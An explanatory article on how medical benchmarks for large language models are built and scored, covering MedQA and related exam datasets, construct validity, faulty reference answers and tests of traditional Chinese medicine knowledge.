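# Testing large language models on medical knowledge: how the tests are built and what their scores show

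## What medical benchmarks are and how they are scored

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers first train a model to predict the next word across a very large collection of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. The collection includes medical textbooks, journal abstracts and health websites, so the models can answer medical questions, often fluently and in detail. Fluent answers can still be wrong, so researchers use benchmarks to test them.

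A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with reference answers and a scoring rule. An item is one question, patient case or passage of text, and its reference answer is the answer the benchmark counts as correct. Every model is tested on the same items under the same rule, so scores can be compared between models and between years. Most of the well-known medical benchmarks consist of exam questions. The figure people quote from them is accuracy, the share of items that a model answered correctly.

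### How an accuracy figure arises

The tester sends the model one question at a time, with an instruction about the form of the answer, such as "reply with a single letter". A short program looks for the letter in the model's reply and compares it with the reference answer. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a rule known as exact match. The web page for Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM MedQA* shows the results for 13 models on 1,000 licensing-exam questions as a grid of ones and zeros. A model's accuracy is the average of its ones and zeros, so a model with 1,222 correct answers out of 1,273 has an accuracy of 96.0%.

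Finding the answer letter in a model's response is usually easy, but failures can lower the score. In the *MedQA* results table from Vals AI, a company that tests language models, Command R+ has an accuracy of 2.65% on questions with four options, where blind guessing would yield about 25%. Ignorance of medicine alone would be unlikely to push a model that far below chance. Vals AI notes that Command R+ had trouble giving answers in the required form and sometimes left out the letter, so its score probably reflects unread answers more than wrong ones.

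### Exam questions, patient cases and term extraction

Medical benchmarks mostly set one of three tasks. The examples below are invented.

A multiple-choice exam question gives the model a short text and a list of options:

> A 30-year-old woman has had palpitations, weight loss and heat intolerance for two months. Her thyroid-stimulating hormone is very low, her free thyroxine is high, and she has antibodies to the thyroid-stimulating hormone receptor. What is the most likely diagnosis? (A) Hashimoto's thyroiditis (B) Graves' disease (C) Iron-deficiency anaemia (D) Addison's disease

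The reference answer is B. The three wrong options are called distractors, and much of a question's difficulty depends on them. Here, only Hashimoto's thyroiditis, another autoimmune thyroid disease, is likely to tempt anyone.

A patient case leaves the options out:

> A 58-year-old man woke in the night with severe pain in his right big toe. The joint is red, hot and swollen. Fluid from the joint contains needle-shaped, negatively birefringent crystals. What is the diagnosis?

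If the reference answer to a question is "gout", a model that replies "acute gouty arthritis" is also right, but a program that compares strings of letters would mark it wrong. A person or a language model therefore has to judge whether the two phrases mean the same thing. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, uses other language models as graders. Almost all of its open-ended tests use two, so that the score does not depend on the habits of one.

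Extraction starts from a sentence in a clinical note:

> The patient has had fever, headache and a dry cough for three days and takes ibuprofen.

The model must find the medical terms and label each by type. The reference answer lists fever, headache and dry cough as symptoms and ibuprofen as a drug. This task is called named entity recognition. The eCream Project's *ECREAM-LLM Leaderboard*, for example, includes it alongside multiple-choice diagnosis and covers emergency medicine in six European languages.

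Accuracy is a poor measure of extraction because a model that found nothing would still label 69% of the words in that sentence correctly, since eleven of the sixteen belong to no medical term. Testers therefore report precision, the share of the model's answers that are correct, and recall, the share of the reference answers that the model found. Suppose the model returns fever as a symptom, ibuprofen as a drug and "three days" as a symptom. Two of its three answers are correct, so its precision is 67%, and it has found two of the four reference terms, so its recall is 50%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is 57% here and is closer to the lower figure than an ordinary average would be. A model can raise its precision by returning only its highest-confidence terms, or its recall by returning nearly everything, but each approach lowers the other measure.

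All three tasks also occur in tests of traditional Chinese medicine (TCM), a medical system with its own diagnostic categories, herbal prescriptions and licensing examinations. A TCM practitioner gathers information through four examinations: looking (above all at the tongue), listening and smelling, asking, and feeling the pulse and body. In the next step, called syndrome differentiation, the practitioner uses the findings to identify a syndrome, a pattern of signs that need not correspond to any one biomedical disease. The syndrome guides the treatment principle, which guides the prescription, usually several herbs with a dose for each. For example, a patient with chills, a cough with thin white sputum, a thin white tongue coating and a floating, tight pulse might be diagnosed with "wind-cold attacking the lung". The treatment principle would be to dispel the wind and cold, and the prescription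 might be a formula based on ephedra. Two patients with the same biomedical diagnosis can have different syndromes and so receive different herbs. A benchmark can test any of these steps, and a model that gets the syndrome wrong will usually get the later steps wrong too.

### History: MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and Med-PaLM

Many commonly quoted scores still come from three collections of questions dating from 2019 to 2022. The early results on them are outdated, but they explain why the tests look as they do.

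MedQA is the best-known medical benchmark. Its questions come from real and mock medical licensing examinations in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan that were freely available online (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020, *What Disease does this Patient Have?*). The English part has 12,723 questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which doctors must pass to practise there. Jin and colleagues deleted one wrong option from each English question, leaving four, and set aside 1,273 questions at random as the test set. People who say "MedQA" without further detail usually mean this English part.

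The systems of 2020 worked in two stages. One component searched 18 medical textbooks for relevant passages, and another, a language model far smaller than today's, used the passages to choose an option. The best system scored 36.7% on the English questions, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Two medical doctors checked a sample of 100 questions and found enough evidence in the textbooks to answer 88 of them. The systems failed because they could not find the right passages or could not combine them. A typical question describes a patient at length and then asks for something one step beyond the diagnosis, such as the gene that causes the disease.

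*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) presents a much larger collection from India, with 193,155 questions across 21 subjects, taken from entrance examinations for postgraduate medical training and from mock tests for them. The questions average about 13 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 117 for the English questions in MedQA, so they lean more towards recall of single facts. The best system tested in the paper answered 47% correctly, while the top candidates in the real examinations averaged about 90%. MedMCQA scores from different papers may not be comparable, because the test set has 6,150 questions but some later papers report results on a set of 4,183, the size of the development set.

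PubMedQA, from 2019, tests reading more than memory. Each item pairs a research question with the abstract of a scientific paper, and the model must answer yes, no or maybe. The abstract comes without its conclusion, as *Large Language Model Benchmarks in Medical Tasks* (2024) explains, so the model has to infer the answer from the methods and results. One question is whether double balloon enteroscopy, a way of examining the small bowel, works safely in a community hospital. The abstract reports 88 procedures on 66 patients, and the reference answer is yes. Experts labelled 1,000 items, half of which form the test set.

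Google's Med-PaLM work made these tests prominent. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022) combined the three collections with four others to form MultiMedQA, and tested a general-purpose model called Flan-PaLM on the multiple-choice parts. The model scored 57.6% on MedMCQA, 79.0% on PubMedQA and 67.6% on MedQA. The MedQA score was more than 17 percentage points above the previous best, and also above the commonly quoted pass mark of about 60%. Results like this led to headlines about AI passing the medical licensing exam. Those headlines were imprecise, because MedQA mixes real and mock questions and no candidate has ever sat it as an exam.

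*Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) reported up to 86.5% on MedQA for Med-PaLM 2, a successor that Google had trained further on medical questions. It also listed 86.1% for a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, which had no such training. The best score had risen by 50 points in three years.

### Where scores stand now

Leading models reached about 96% on MedQA in 2025 and early 2026. In Vals AI's table of 16 April 2026, OpenAI's o1 ranks first with 96.52%, followed by GPT 5.1 with 96.38% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 96.37%. First and third place differ by three questions in 2,000, well inside the confidence interval (the range of chance variation around a score) for a test of that size. Vals AI has since archived the test as saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to separate good models from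 better ones, and no longer runs it on new releases. Its stated reason is that almost all recent models exceed 95%. This slightly overstates the scores, since GPT 5.2 has 94.13% in the same table and Claude Sonnet 4.6 has 92.06%, but little room for improvement remains.

Some MedQA questions have no good answer. A physician who reviewed a sample of them for Warner and colleagues found one about the appearance of a young woman's nails that depends on a missing photograph. A model can still choose the right answer by luck, by inference from the options, or because the question was in its training data. MedQA has been public since 2020, so this last possibility, called contamination, applies to the whole test.

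The same model can also get different scores on the same benchmark. Vals AI drew 2,000 questions at random from MedQA, whose official test set has 1,273, so its scores are not strictly comparable with those from the official set. It measured 93.01% for OpenAI's o1-preview, whereas *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) reports 96%. Different questions or prompts could account for the three-point difference, which is larger than the gap between first and fifteenth place in the Vals AI table.

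A recent paper may report results from older models. *Performance of large language models in medical licensing examinations* (Nouri, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2025) pooled 36 studies and found an average accuracy of 72%. The paper appeared in November 2025, but the studies date from 2023 and 2024 and mostly tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When it was published, state-of-the-art accuracy was already more than 20 points higher than that average.

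Harder tests leave models more room to improve. Warner and colleagues tested 61 models, from small ones that fit on a single graphics card to the leading commercial systems of late 2025. Average accuracy was 78% on MedQA but 24% on MedXpertQA, a set of specialist questions with about ten options each. Their overall ranking uses win rate instead of accuracy. For each benchmark, they calculate the share of the other models that a given model beats, counting a tie as half a win. They then average these shares across benchmarks, giving larger benchmarks somewhat more weight. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest win rate, 0.66, on the tests with checkable answers. This figure is easy to mistake for the share of questions answered correctly, but it measures the model's standing among the models compared and would change if others were added.

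### A score of 96% and a reliable model

A score of 96% on a medical test means that the model answered 96% of the questions correctly. For each question, someone had already chosen the relevant facts about the patient, written them down clearly, and listed the right answer among four options. To be reliable in a clinic, a model has to work without this preparation. Its reliability also depends on which errors it makes, but accuracy counts a tenfold overdose and a misremembered enzyme as one wrong answer each. Construct validity is whether a test measures the ability people take it to measure, and a high score cannot establish it.

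Models with nearly the same exam score can differ widely in the quality of their written answers. Flan-PaLM scored 67.6% on MedQA, and Med-PaLM, the same model after additional tuning on a few examples of good answers, scored 67.2%. In 2022, Singhal and colleagues also had clinicians judge long answers to questions that ordinary people ask about their health. The clinicians found 61.9% of Flan-PaLM's answers in line with scientific consensus, compared with 92.6% of Med-PaLM's and 92.9% of answers written by clinicians. They thought 29.7% of Flan-PaLM's answers could lead to harm, compared with 5.8% of Med-PaLM's. The set had only 140 questions, but a difference of 30 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

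The order of models can also change with the task. Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranked first on Warner and colleagues' tests with checkable answers but eighth of twelve on their open-ended tests, where GPT-5.2 ranked first. One of the two usual graders was also an OpenAI model, so the exact order calls for some caution. Gong and colleagues, who reviewed 39 medical benchmarks, report that leading models score 84–90% on tests of knowledge and 45–69% on tests that imitate clinical practice. It is believable that models do worse on the practice tests, but the size of the gap means less because the two groups of tests use different items, scoring rules and often different models. Meeting 60% of a list of grading criteria is also not equivalent to answering 60% of exam questions correctly.

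Qiao Jin, a medical AI researcher, suggests on a personal blog that exam questions are best used as an inexpensive screen. In Jin's view, a model that cannot score above 60% on MedQA should not proceed to clinical evaluation, much as a student who fails the licensing exam cannot treat patients. This is a sensible use of the test, though by April 2026 more than 80 of the 95 entries in the Vals AI table had scored above 60%.

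## Choosing what to test and preparing exam questions

A tester should start by writing down what they want a high score to show a model can do, for whom, and under what conditions, because this claim determines which questions belong in the test. Someone who uses MedQA as a screen needs to claim only that a model that fails it does not know enough medicine to be worth testing further, but people who quote a benchmark score usually want to claim more.

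Suppose a clinic is considering a chatbot to answer questions from adults with type 2 diabetes about their medicines. Exam questions can help show that the model knows what a newly qualified doctor should know about diabetes drugs. On their own, they can't show that it gives patients safe advice, because a real patient may not mention a fact that an exam question would include, such as kidney disease. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) attributes the gap between benchmark scores and results in practice to unstated assumptions, for example that users ask one clear question at a time. Listing its assumptions next to the score would at least help the clinic see what it has not tested.

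### Evidence for construct validity

Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. They still disagree about what makes a test valid. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts. For Cronbach and Meehl, who introduced the term in 1955, scores on a valid test relate to other measurements as theory predicts. Messick and Kane ask whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation and use of the score. Borsboom requires that the ability really exists and causes the scores. Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account for language models because it gives an ability a definite meaning without assuming that it really exists inside the model. Messick and Kane's account is probably easier for someone building a medical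 test to work with, since it starts from the claim that the score is meant to support, although the evidence to collect is much the same in practice.

The questions should cover the whole ability being tested. For the diabetes chatbot, the clinic would list the topics patients need to ask about, such as missed doses, low blood sugar, kidney disease, alcohol and pregnancy, and decide how many questions to write on each. Common topics need more questions, and so do dangerous ones, since a mistake about insulin can kill. Without such a plan, which test-makers call a blueprint, a test tends to cover whatever was easy to find. Freiesleben describes this incomplete coverage, known as construct underrepresentation, as a central threat in language-model research. A test with 200 questions on how metformin works and none on low blood sugar would be an extreme case.

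A test's scores should also agree with scores from other tests of the same ability (convergent validity), and agree less with scores from tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). The clinic could rank ten models on its own diabetes questions, then rank them again on another team's diabetes questions. The two rankings should be similar, and each should be less similar to a ranking based on surgical anatomy questions.

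This kind of evidence is hard to interpret for language models. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 general capability and safety benchmarks and compared the rankings. Rankings on reasoning tests often matched those on knowledge tests as closely as they matched those on other reasoning tests. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject. Two multiple-choice diabetes tests might therefore agree mainly because both are multiple-choice. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) points to model size as another explanation. Larger models do better on almost everything, so tests of quite different abilities can put models in the same order. The clinic can reduce both problems by comparing models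 of similar size and choosing a second test in a different format.

The most persuasive evidence links test scores to something outside the test that people care about. This link is called criterion validity, or predictive validity if the outcome comes later. For the chatbot, pharmacists could rate ten models' answers to 300 real patient questions without knowing which model wrote which answer. If models with higher test scores gave fewer unsafe answers, the score would help the clinic choose a model. If they didn't, adding more questions of the same kind probably wouldn't help. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) argues that medical benchmarks need such checks as much as psychological tests do, and proposes using hospital records for them.

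### What audits of existing benchmarks have found

Many benchmarks come with little evidence of this kind. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search and screening by a language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. Of these, 78% defined the ability they tested, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Benchmark builders often chose questions for convenience, with 12% of the benchmarks taking all their items from readily available datasets and another 27% taking some.

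These percentages are approximate. Two people reviewed each of 46 papers, and their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance level and 1 is complete agreement). The review also covers only conference papers, so it leaves out medical benchmarks published in journals. Its checklist is still a good starting point for a medical test. The checklist covers defining the ability, measuring nothing else, choosing representative items, stating the limits of reused data, preparing for contamination, using statistics, analysing errors and justifying the test's validity.

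*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MedCheck, a longer checklist for medicine with 46 criteria that range from a benchmark's design to its long-term maintenance. A language model first scored 56 medical benchmarks on each criterion, using their papers and documentation, and three language-processing researchers with experience in clinical informatics then corrected the scores. They found no clear expert review of the data in 31 of the 56, and no attempt to deal with contamination in 49. Thirty came with a convincing argument that their content covered the field they were meant to test, and 21 used highly realistic clinical scenarios.

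The reviewers relied on public documents, so some benchmarks may have had undocumented checks. The criteria also differ in importance. Half of the benchmarks did not follow any medical standard such as the ICD (International Classification of Diseases). Following a standard matters for a test of coding hospital records, but hardly for a test of when to stop metformin. Missing expert review is more serious, because a wrong reference answer damages any kind of test.

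A checklist of this kind gives little idea of what the questions are about. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) examined the content of six public collections of health questions from consumers, including web searches, forum posts, simulated conversations and questions about fitness-tracker data. They sorted 20,034 queries by 16 characteristics, such as age group, condition and purpose, and had 18,707 left after removing those from health professionals. GPT-5.2 did most of the labelling, and a rule-based program handled the fitness-tracker data. The labels seem good enough for this purpose, since a second model, Claude Opus 4.5, agreed with 90% of them on one collection, and two physicians found 97% of the labels reasonable in a sample of 80 queries.

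Managing a chronic disease was the purpose of 5.5% of the queries, whereas chronic conditions are the main reason for 39% of US doctor's office visits. The figures for preventive care were 2.7% and 23%. Only 6.4% of queries were about children, and only 4.6% were about people over 65. Suicidal thoughts came up in 73 queries. Of these, 62 were forum posts and only 9 came from the newer collections of conversations and tracker data. Diabetes appeared in 244 queries, or 1.3%, so if someone scored the whole set for accuracy, a model could get every diabetes query wrong and still reach 98.7%.

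Office visits are an imperfect comparison, because people ask chatbots about things they would never book an appointment for. Many older people also do not mention their age, so they were probably labeled as ordinary adults. Rajkomar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether models do worse on the rare topics. The diabetes clinic does not need to resolve these issues, but it will have to find or write more questions, because the six collections together contain only 244 queries on diabetes, and not all of those are about medicines.

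### Preparing the questions

Test builders usually start with past examination papers. Some exam boards release them, and publishers and revision websites offer many more questions, often from mock exams. Builders should record the examination, year, source and licence of each question, including those from traditional Chinese medicine (TCM) licensing examinations. The year matters because correct answers change. For example, a 2010 question about the next drug after metformin for a patient with heart failure predates the SGLT2 inhibitors, which doctors now often choose.

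The builder then converts every question to one format, with a stem (the text of the question), the options, the letter of the reference answer and the recorded details. Many exam papers exist only as scans or web pages, and conversion can damage the text. The physician who reviewed samples from four collections for Warner and colleagues found a question about the correct blade angle for a dental procedure whose four options read "A", "B", "C" and "D". Another begins "Sho structured primi gravida", which was probably once "short-statured primigravida", a short woman in her first pregnancy. Simple programs can catch many such faults by flagging any stem that mentions a picture, any option that only repeats its letter, and any reference answer that matches none of the options. When several questions share one patient case, the builder has to copy the case into each of them.

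The next step is to look for duplicates. The simplest method is to put all text in lower case, strip out punctuation and extra spaces, and look for identical stems. Near-copies need a looser comparison, such as the share of words that two stems have in common. A person then has to decide whether they are duplicates, because changing "low potassium" to "high potassium" makes a new question. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) reports ten pairs of questions with identical stems in MedBullets, a 303-question set of licensing-style cases. Four of those pairs also had identical options. Each such pair counts one piece of knowledge twice and makes the test look larger than it is. Copies shared between training and test questions are worse, because a model may have been trained on them. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a test of step-by-step medical reasoning, reports finding and removing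 nine such copies.

Questions from past papers come with wrong options, called distractors, but test builders may want more of them to lower the score expected from guessing, which is 25% with four options and 10% with ten. A good distractor is clearly wrong to an expert but tempting to someone with partial knowledge. For example, if a question asks which drug is most likely to cause low blood sugar and the reference answer is gliclazide, then metformin, sitagliptin and empagliflozin are good distractors because they are also diabetes drugs. Amoxicillin is a poor one because anyone who recognises it as an antibiotic can rule it out. Insulin is unsuitable because it would be a second right answer.

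Adding options in bulk creates many faults. When experts reviewed the rewritten questions and the added options for *MedXpertQA* (2025), they corrected inapplicable options in 399 text questions. Checking the options is worthwhile because models rely heavily on them. When Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the options from 2,576 questions, the average accuracy of twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, although some exam questions make little sense without their options.

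Experts should then answer each question before they see the reference answer, because it is easy to agree with a plausible answer once you have read it. They then compare the two answers and flag missing information, outdated advice or a second defensible answer. Even an inexpensive check finds plain errors. Medical students who reviewed questions for *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) found one whose reference answer gave the glossopharyngeal nerve as the nerve for chewing, although the correct answer, the trigeminal nerve, was among the options.

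Expert review does not always show whether a reference answer is wrong. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), clinicians with UK training reviewed 319 MedQA questions. A version of GPT-4 had answered 80% of these incorrectly, according to the reference answers. When both clinicians disagreed with a reference answer, the researchers could not tell whether the answer was wrong, the question was hard, or British and American practice differed. The diabetes clinic should therefore use reviewers who practise where its patients live, though some disagreements between practitioners will remain.

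Finally, the builder records the subject and difficulty of each question. Subject labels let the builder check the finished test against the blueprint and score each subject separately, which can reveal that a model is strong in anatomy but weak in insulin dosing. The best measure of difficulty is the share of real candidates who answered correctly, if the exam board publishes it. Otherwise, builders can use models' results. Of the 3,076 questions in Nananukul and Kejriwal's main comparison, 1,448 were answered correctly by all twelve models and 107 by none, so only about half of the questions helped to separate the models.

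Keeping only the questions that models get wrong concentrates the faulty ones. Nananukul and Kejriwal used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, to audit the reference answers. It flagged the answer as wrong, outdated or open to dispute for 65 of the 107 questions that every model missed, compared with none of 60 questions that every model answered correctly. No clinician has confirmed these results, and the auditing model may make some of the same mistakes as the models whose answers it agreed with. Still, the difference between 61% and zero is large, so anyone who selects questions for difficulty should check them with particular care.

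### Past papers or generated questions

A test builder can also generate questions, rather than collect them, from a knowledge base, which is a structured collection of facts such as "avoid metformin in severe kidney impairment". A language model or simpler program turns the fact into a question ("Which of these drugs should a patient with severe kidney impairment avoid?"), uses metformin as the reference answer, and picks distractors from the diabetes drugs without that warning. The clinic could produce thousands of new questions this way on the topics in its blueprint and trace every answer to a source.

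This method can fail because a drug with no warning in the knowledge base may still be unsafe. Patients with severe kidney impairment should also avoid exenatide. If the knowledge base lacks that fact, the program may use exenatide as a wrong option, and the question will have two right answers. Questions built from single facts also tend to test recall rather than the ability to combine several facts, which a good exam question requires.

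Such errors can affect a large part of a test. MedCalc-Bench asks models to calculate medical scores, such as a patient's risk of bleeding, from a written description of the patient. GPT-3.5 matched descriptions to calculators, GPT-4 extracted the relevant values, and scripts calculated the reference answers. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro recompute the answer to each of the 1,047 test questions five times, and accepted a new answer when at least four runs agreed. They concluded that at least 27% of the original answers were probably wrong or impossible to calculate from the description. Leading models scored 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the new answers than against the original ones.

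A model also produced the new answers, so the physicians' part of the study is stronger evidence. Three physicians worked out the scores for 50 of the most disputed cases. The new answers matched theirs in 74% of these cases, and the original answers matched in 20%. The new answers were clearly better, but the researchers chose cases with large disagreements, so these figures don't give an error rate for the whole test. Other tests based on patient records can also have many faulty answers. In one version of *ClinicalBench* (2026), which asks questions about hospital admissions, a physician on the project rated only 44% of the reference answers as fully correct and 29.5% as wrong.

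Experts wrote the questions in past exam papers for a real purpose, and often thousands of candidates have answered them, which exposes bad questions and provides a human score for comparison. But the questions follow an exam syllabus that may have little to do with the intended use, and they may be in a model's training data. The clinic would do best to use past questions where suitable ones exist and generate new ones for the gaps, have experts check both sets in the same way, and score each set separately. If it can check only 300 questions, those will probably be more useful than 5,000 unchecked ones.

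### Wrong reference answers near the top of the scale

Exam questions contain errors too. For *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), a paper on Google's Med-Gemini models, at least three US physicians answered each of the 1,273 questions in the MedQA test set, judged its reference answer and noted any missing information. The researchers repeatedly sampled three physicians' votes on each question and counted a fault only when all three agreed. On average, 3.8% of questions lacked information such as a figure, 2.9% probably had a wrong reference answer, and 0.7% were ambiguous. If these categories do not overlap, about 7.4% of the test is faulty, or 94 questions. This is a cautious estimate, since the researchers discarded up to 20.9% of the questions when a majority vote was enough.

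Wrong reference answers put a limit on the score that medical knowledge alone can achieve. If 5% of them are wrong, a model that always gives the medically correct answer scores 95%, because it loses a point on every faulty question. More generally:

score = a(1 − e) + me

Here e is the share of questions with a wrong reference answer, a is the model's accuracy on the sound questions, and m is the share of the faulty questions on which it chooses the same wrong answer as the benchmark. With e at 5%, three imaginary models would score as follows:

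| Model | Accuracy on sound questions (a) | Matches with wrong reference answers (m) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 95.0% |
| Strong | 98% | 0% | 93.1% |
| Strong, with the test in its training data | 98% | 80% | 97.1% |

The last model has less medical knowledge than the perfect one but scores two points higher. This could happen through contamination, or because the model learned the same outdated advice that the question's author relied on.

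Something similar seems to occur on MedQA. Removing the questions with missing information or wrong reference answers raised Med-Gemini's accuracy only from 91.1% to 91.8%, which implies that the model had matched the reference answer on roughly 80% of the questions removed. Some of those matches are legitimate, because a model can often work out the answer without the missing picture. But a model that missed all the faulty questions, which make up 7.4% of the test, could score at most 92.6%. The leading models now reach about 96%, so they presumably match the reference answer on many questions that physicians consider faulty.

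Faulty questions do not always change the order of models. The 107 questions that all twelve models missed lower every score equally, by about 3.5 points. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed all 125 questions that their audit had found to have doubtful answers, the ranking of the twelve models stayed the same. Faulty questions are most likely to change the order when two models' scores are very close. On MedQA, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna tied at 94.66% in their comparison, and DeepSeek V4 Pro followed at 94.42%, a difference of three questions. If 2.9% of the reference answers are wrong, about 37 questions are affected, so a lead of three is little evidence of better medical knowledge. To choose between two such models, one can ask a physician to read the questions on which the models' answers differ, which takes far less time than checking the whole test.

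## Testing knowledge of traditional medicine

Traditional Chinese medicine (TCM) shares some words with biomedicine but gives them other meanings, so a model can do well on MedQA and know little about TCM. An invented question in the style of China's licensing exam for TCM practitioners shows the problem:

> A 45-year-old man has had a poor appetite, loose stools and fatigue for six months. His tongue is pale with a thin white coating, and his pulse is weak. Which formula is most suitable? (A) Ephedra Decoction (B) White Tiger Decoction (C) Four Gentlemen Decoction (D) Six-Ingredient Rehmannia Pill (E) Major Bupleurum Decoction

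The reference answer is C. The signs indicate spleen qi deficiency, a syndrome for which Four Gentlemen Decoction is the standard formula. "Spleen" here means a group of functions that includes digestion, so knowing about the organ that filters blood doesn't help. A biomedical doctor would probably want blood tests, which are not among the options.

Training a model on medicine does not close this gap. *TCM-Eval* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on 6,099 TCM exam questions. MedGemma-27B, which Google built for medicine, scored 48.8%, while Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model of similar size from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 85.0%. Chinese medical benchmarks can't replace a TCM test either, because most of them cover mainly biomedicine, as *TCMBench* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out. Even two biomedical exams can give different results. *KorMedMCQA*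 (2024) compared 59 models' scores on Korean licensing exams and on MedQA, and found them no more closely related than scores on MedQA and a test from a different field.

### What a TCM test has to cover

The licensing exam is a reasonable starting point for a blueprint. Yu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TCMD*, built a 600-question test that follows the official weighting:

| Part | Questions | Subjects |
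|---|---|---|
| Foundations | 140 | Theory, diagnosis, herbs, formulas |
| Classical texts | 20 | Four works, such as the *Treatise on Cold Damage* |
| Clinical TCM | 300 | Internal medicine, surgery, gynaecology, paediatrics, acupuncture |
| Biomedicine | 120 | Internal medicine, diagnostics, infectious diseases |
| Ethics and law | 20 | Medical ethics, health regulations |

The last two parts need no knowledge of TCM. A model that answered all 140 of those questions correctly and guessed on the rest, which have five options each, would score about 39%. A tester should therefore report scores on the TCM subjects separately. The law questions apply only in China, so a test for another country needs its own law questions.

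Tests include very few questions on classical texts, although practitioners still use these texts as clinical guides and models find their Literary Chinese hard. GPT-4 correctly answered 7 of the 20 classics questions in Yu and colleagues' test, where one more correct answer would have raised its score by five percentage points. *TCM-3CEVAL* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) devotes 150 of its 450 questions to classical texts and schools of thought. A DeepSeek model scored highest on every part of that test, but it scored only 71.8% on the classics, compared with 88.6% on basic knowledge. Among the basic subjects, the other models did worst on acupuncture channels and points, a weakness that would not be visible in an overall exam score.

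### The main collections

Of the six collections in the table, the two from 2026 are by far the largest. *TCMQA* (Huang, Lin and Lin, 2026) contains only exam questions, while *LingLanMedBench* (Hua, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also includes patient cases and the extraction of medical terms. TCM-Ladder, a 2025 collection that also uses images, is larger still, with about 52,000 items by Cheng and colleagues' count.

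| Collection | Items | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| TCMD | 3,451, of which 600 for testing | Licensing questions from reference books and TCM enthusiasts |
| TCMBench | 5,473 | Practice questions for the licensing exam |
| TCM-3CEval | 450 | Textbooks, classical texts, clinical cases |
| TCM-Eval | 6,099 | Ten years' exams from 2003 to 2024, plus 600 new questions |
| LingLanMedBench | 25,620, of which 1,832 from the licensing exam | Exams, databases of TCM facts, clinical and classical texts |
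| TCMQA | 38,279 | Practice exams and past licensing papers |

Five of the six tests draw on the same national exam and probably share questions, so similar model rankings across them are weak evidence that the tests measure TCM ability. *MTCMB* (2025) adds open questions and extraction, but 6,000 of its 7,100 items come from exams, by Hua and colleagues' count. The tests also differ in weighting. TCMBench has 100 standard questions from each of 16 branches, so a small branch counts as much as internal medicine in that part of the test.

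TCMQA is the easiest to check. Huang, Lin and Lin released the questions, the evaluation code, every model's answer to every question, and the responses of 101 licensed practitioners. They describe earlier TCM tests as closed or only partly released. TCM-3CEval runs on MedBench, a Chinese evaluation platform, and TCM-Eval has a public leaderboard. Hua and colleagues have published LingLanMedBench's questions and scoring scripts but are withholding the reference answers until a journal accepts their paper. Until then, nobody else can score a model on the test or check the reference answers for errors.

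### TCMQA: scores from 19% to 78%

Most of TCMQA's source papers were PDF files, which Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B language model converted into records with a question, five options and an answer. A program discarded incomplete records. Of the 38,279 questions, 2,386 have more than one correct option, and a model gets credit for those only if it chooses all the correct options and no others. Practitioners labelled 4,801 of the questions by subject, sometimes with several labels each. The internal medicine label applied to 41% of these, herbs and formulas to 31%, theory to 27%, classical texts to 15%, and acupuncture and regulation to about 10% each.

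Huang, Lin and Lin tested 29 open models with 0.27 to 14.8 billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers adjusted during training, and their count is a rough measure of a model's size. Each model had to answer within 16 tokens, too few to reason in writing first. Scores ran from 18.95% for Gemma-3-270M, about what guessing would yield, to 77.98% for Qwen2.5-14B.

Larger models scored higher within each family, but size predicted little across families. Qwen2-1.5B scored 60.8%. Google's Gemma-3-12B, with eight times as many parameters, scored 39.6%, and OLMo-2-13B, from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 26.3%. Huang, Lin and Lin conclude that training data matters far more than size, and that the Qwen models do well because they were trained on much more Chinese text.

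That is plausible, but the study did not measure the models' training data. Its nine model families come from only three developers, and Alibaba is the only Chinese one, so the results can't separate the effect of training data from any other advantage Qwen has. Qwen2.5-14B also prepared the questions and then scored highest on them. If it filled a gap in a damaged scan with its own answer, it would tend to give the same answer when tested and be marked correct, and related models might too.

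### Knowledge of TCM, of Chinese or of the exam

A high score on TCMQA depends on the ability to read Chinese, knowledge of traditional Chinese medicine and familiarity with what the examiners want. The 21-point gap between Qwen2-1.5B and Gemma-3-12B could come from differences in any of the three.

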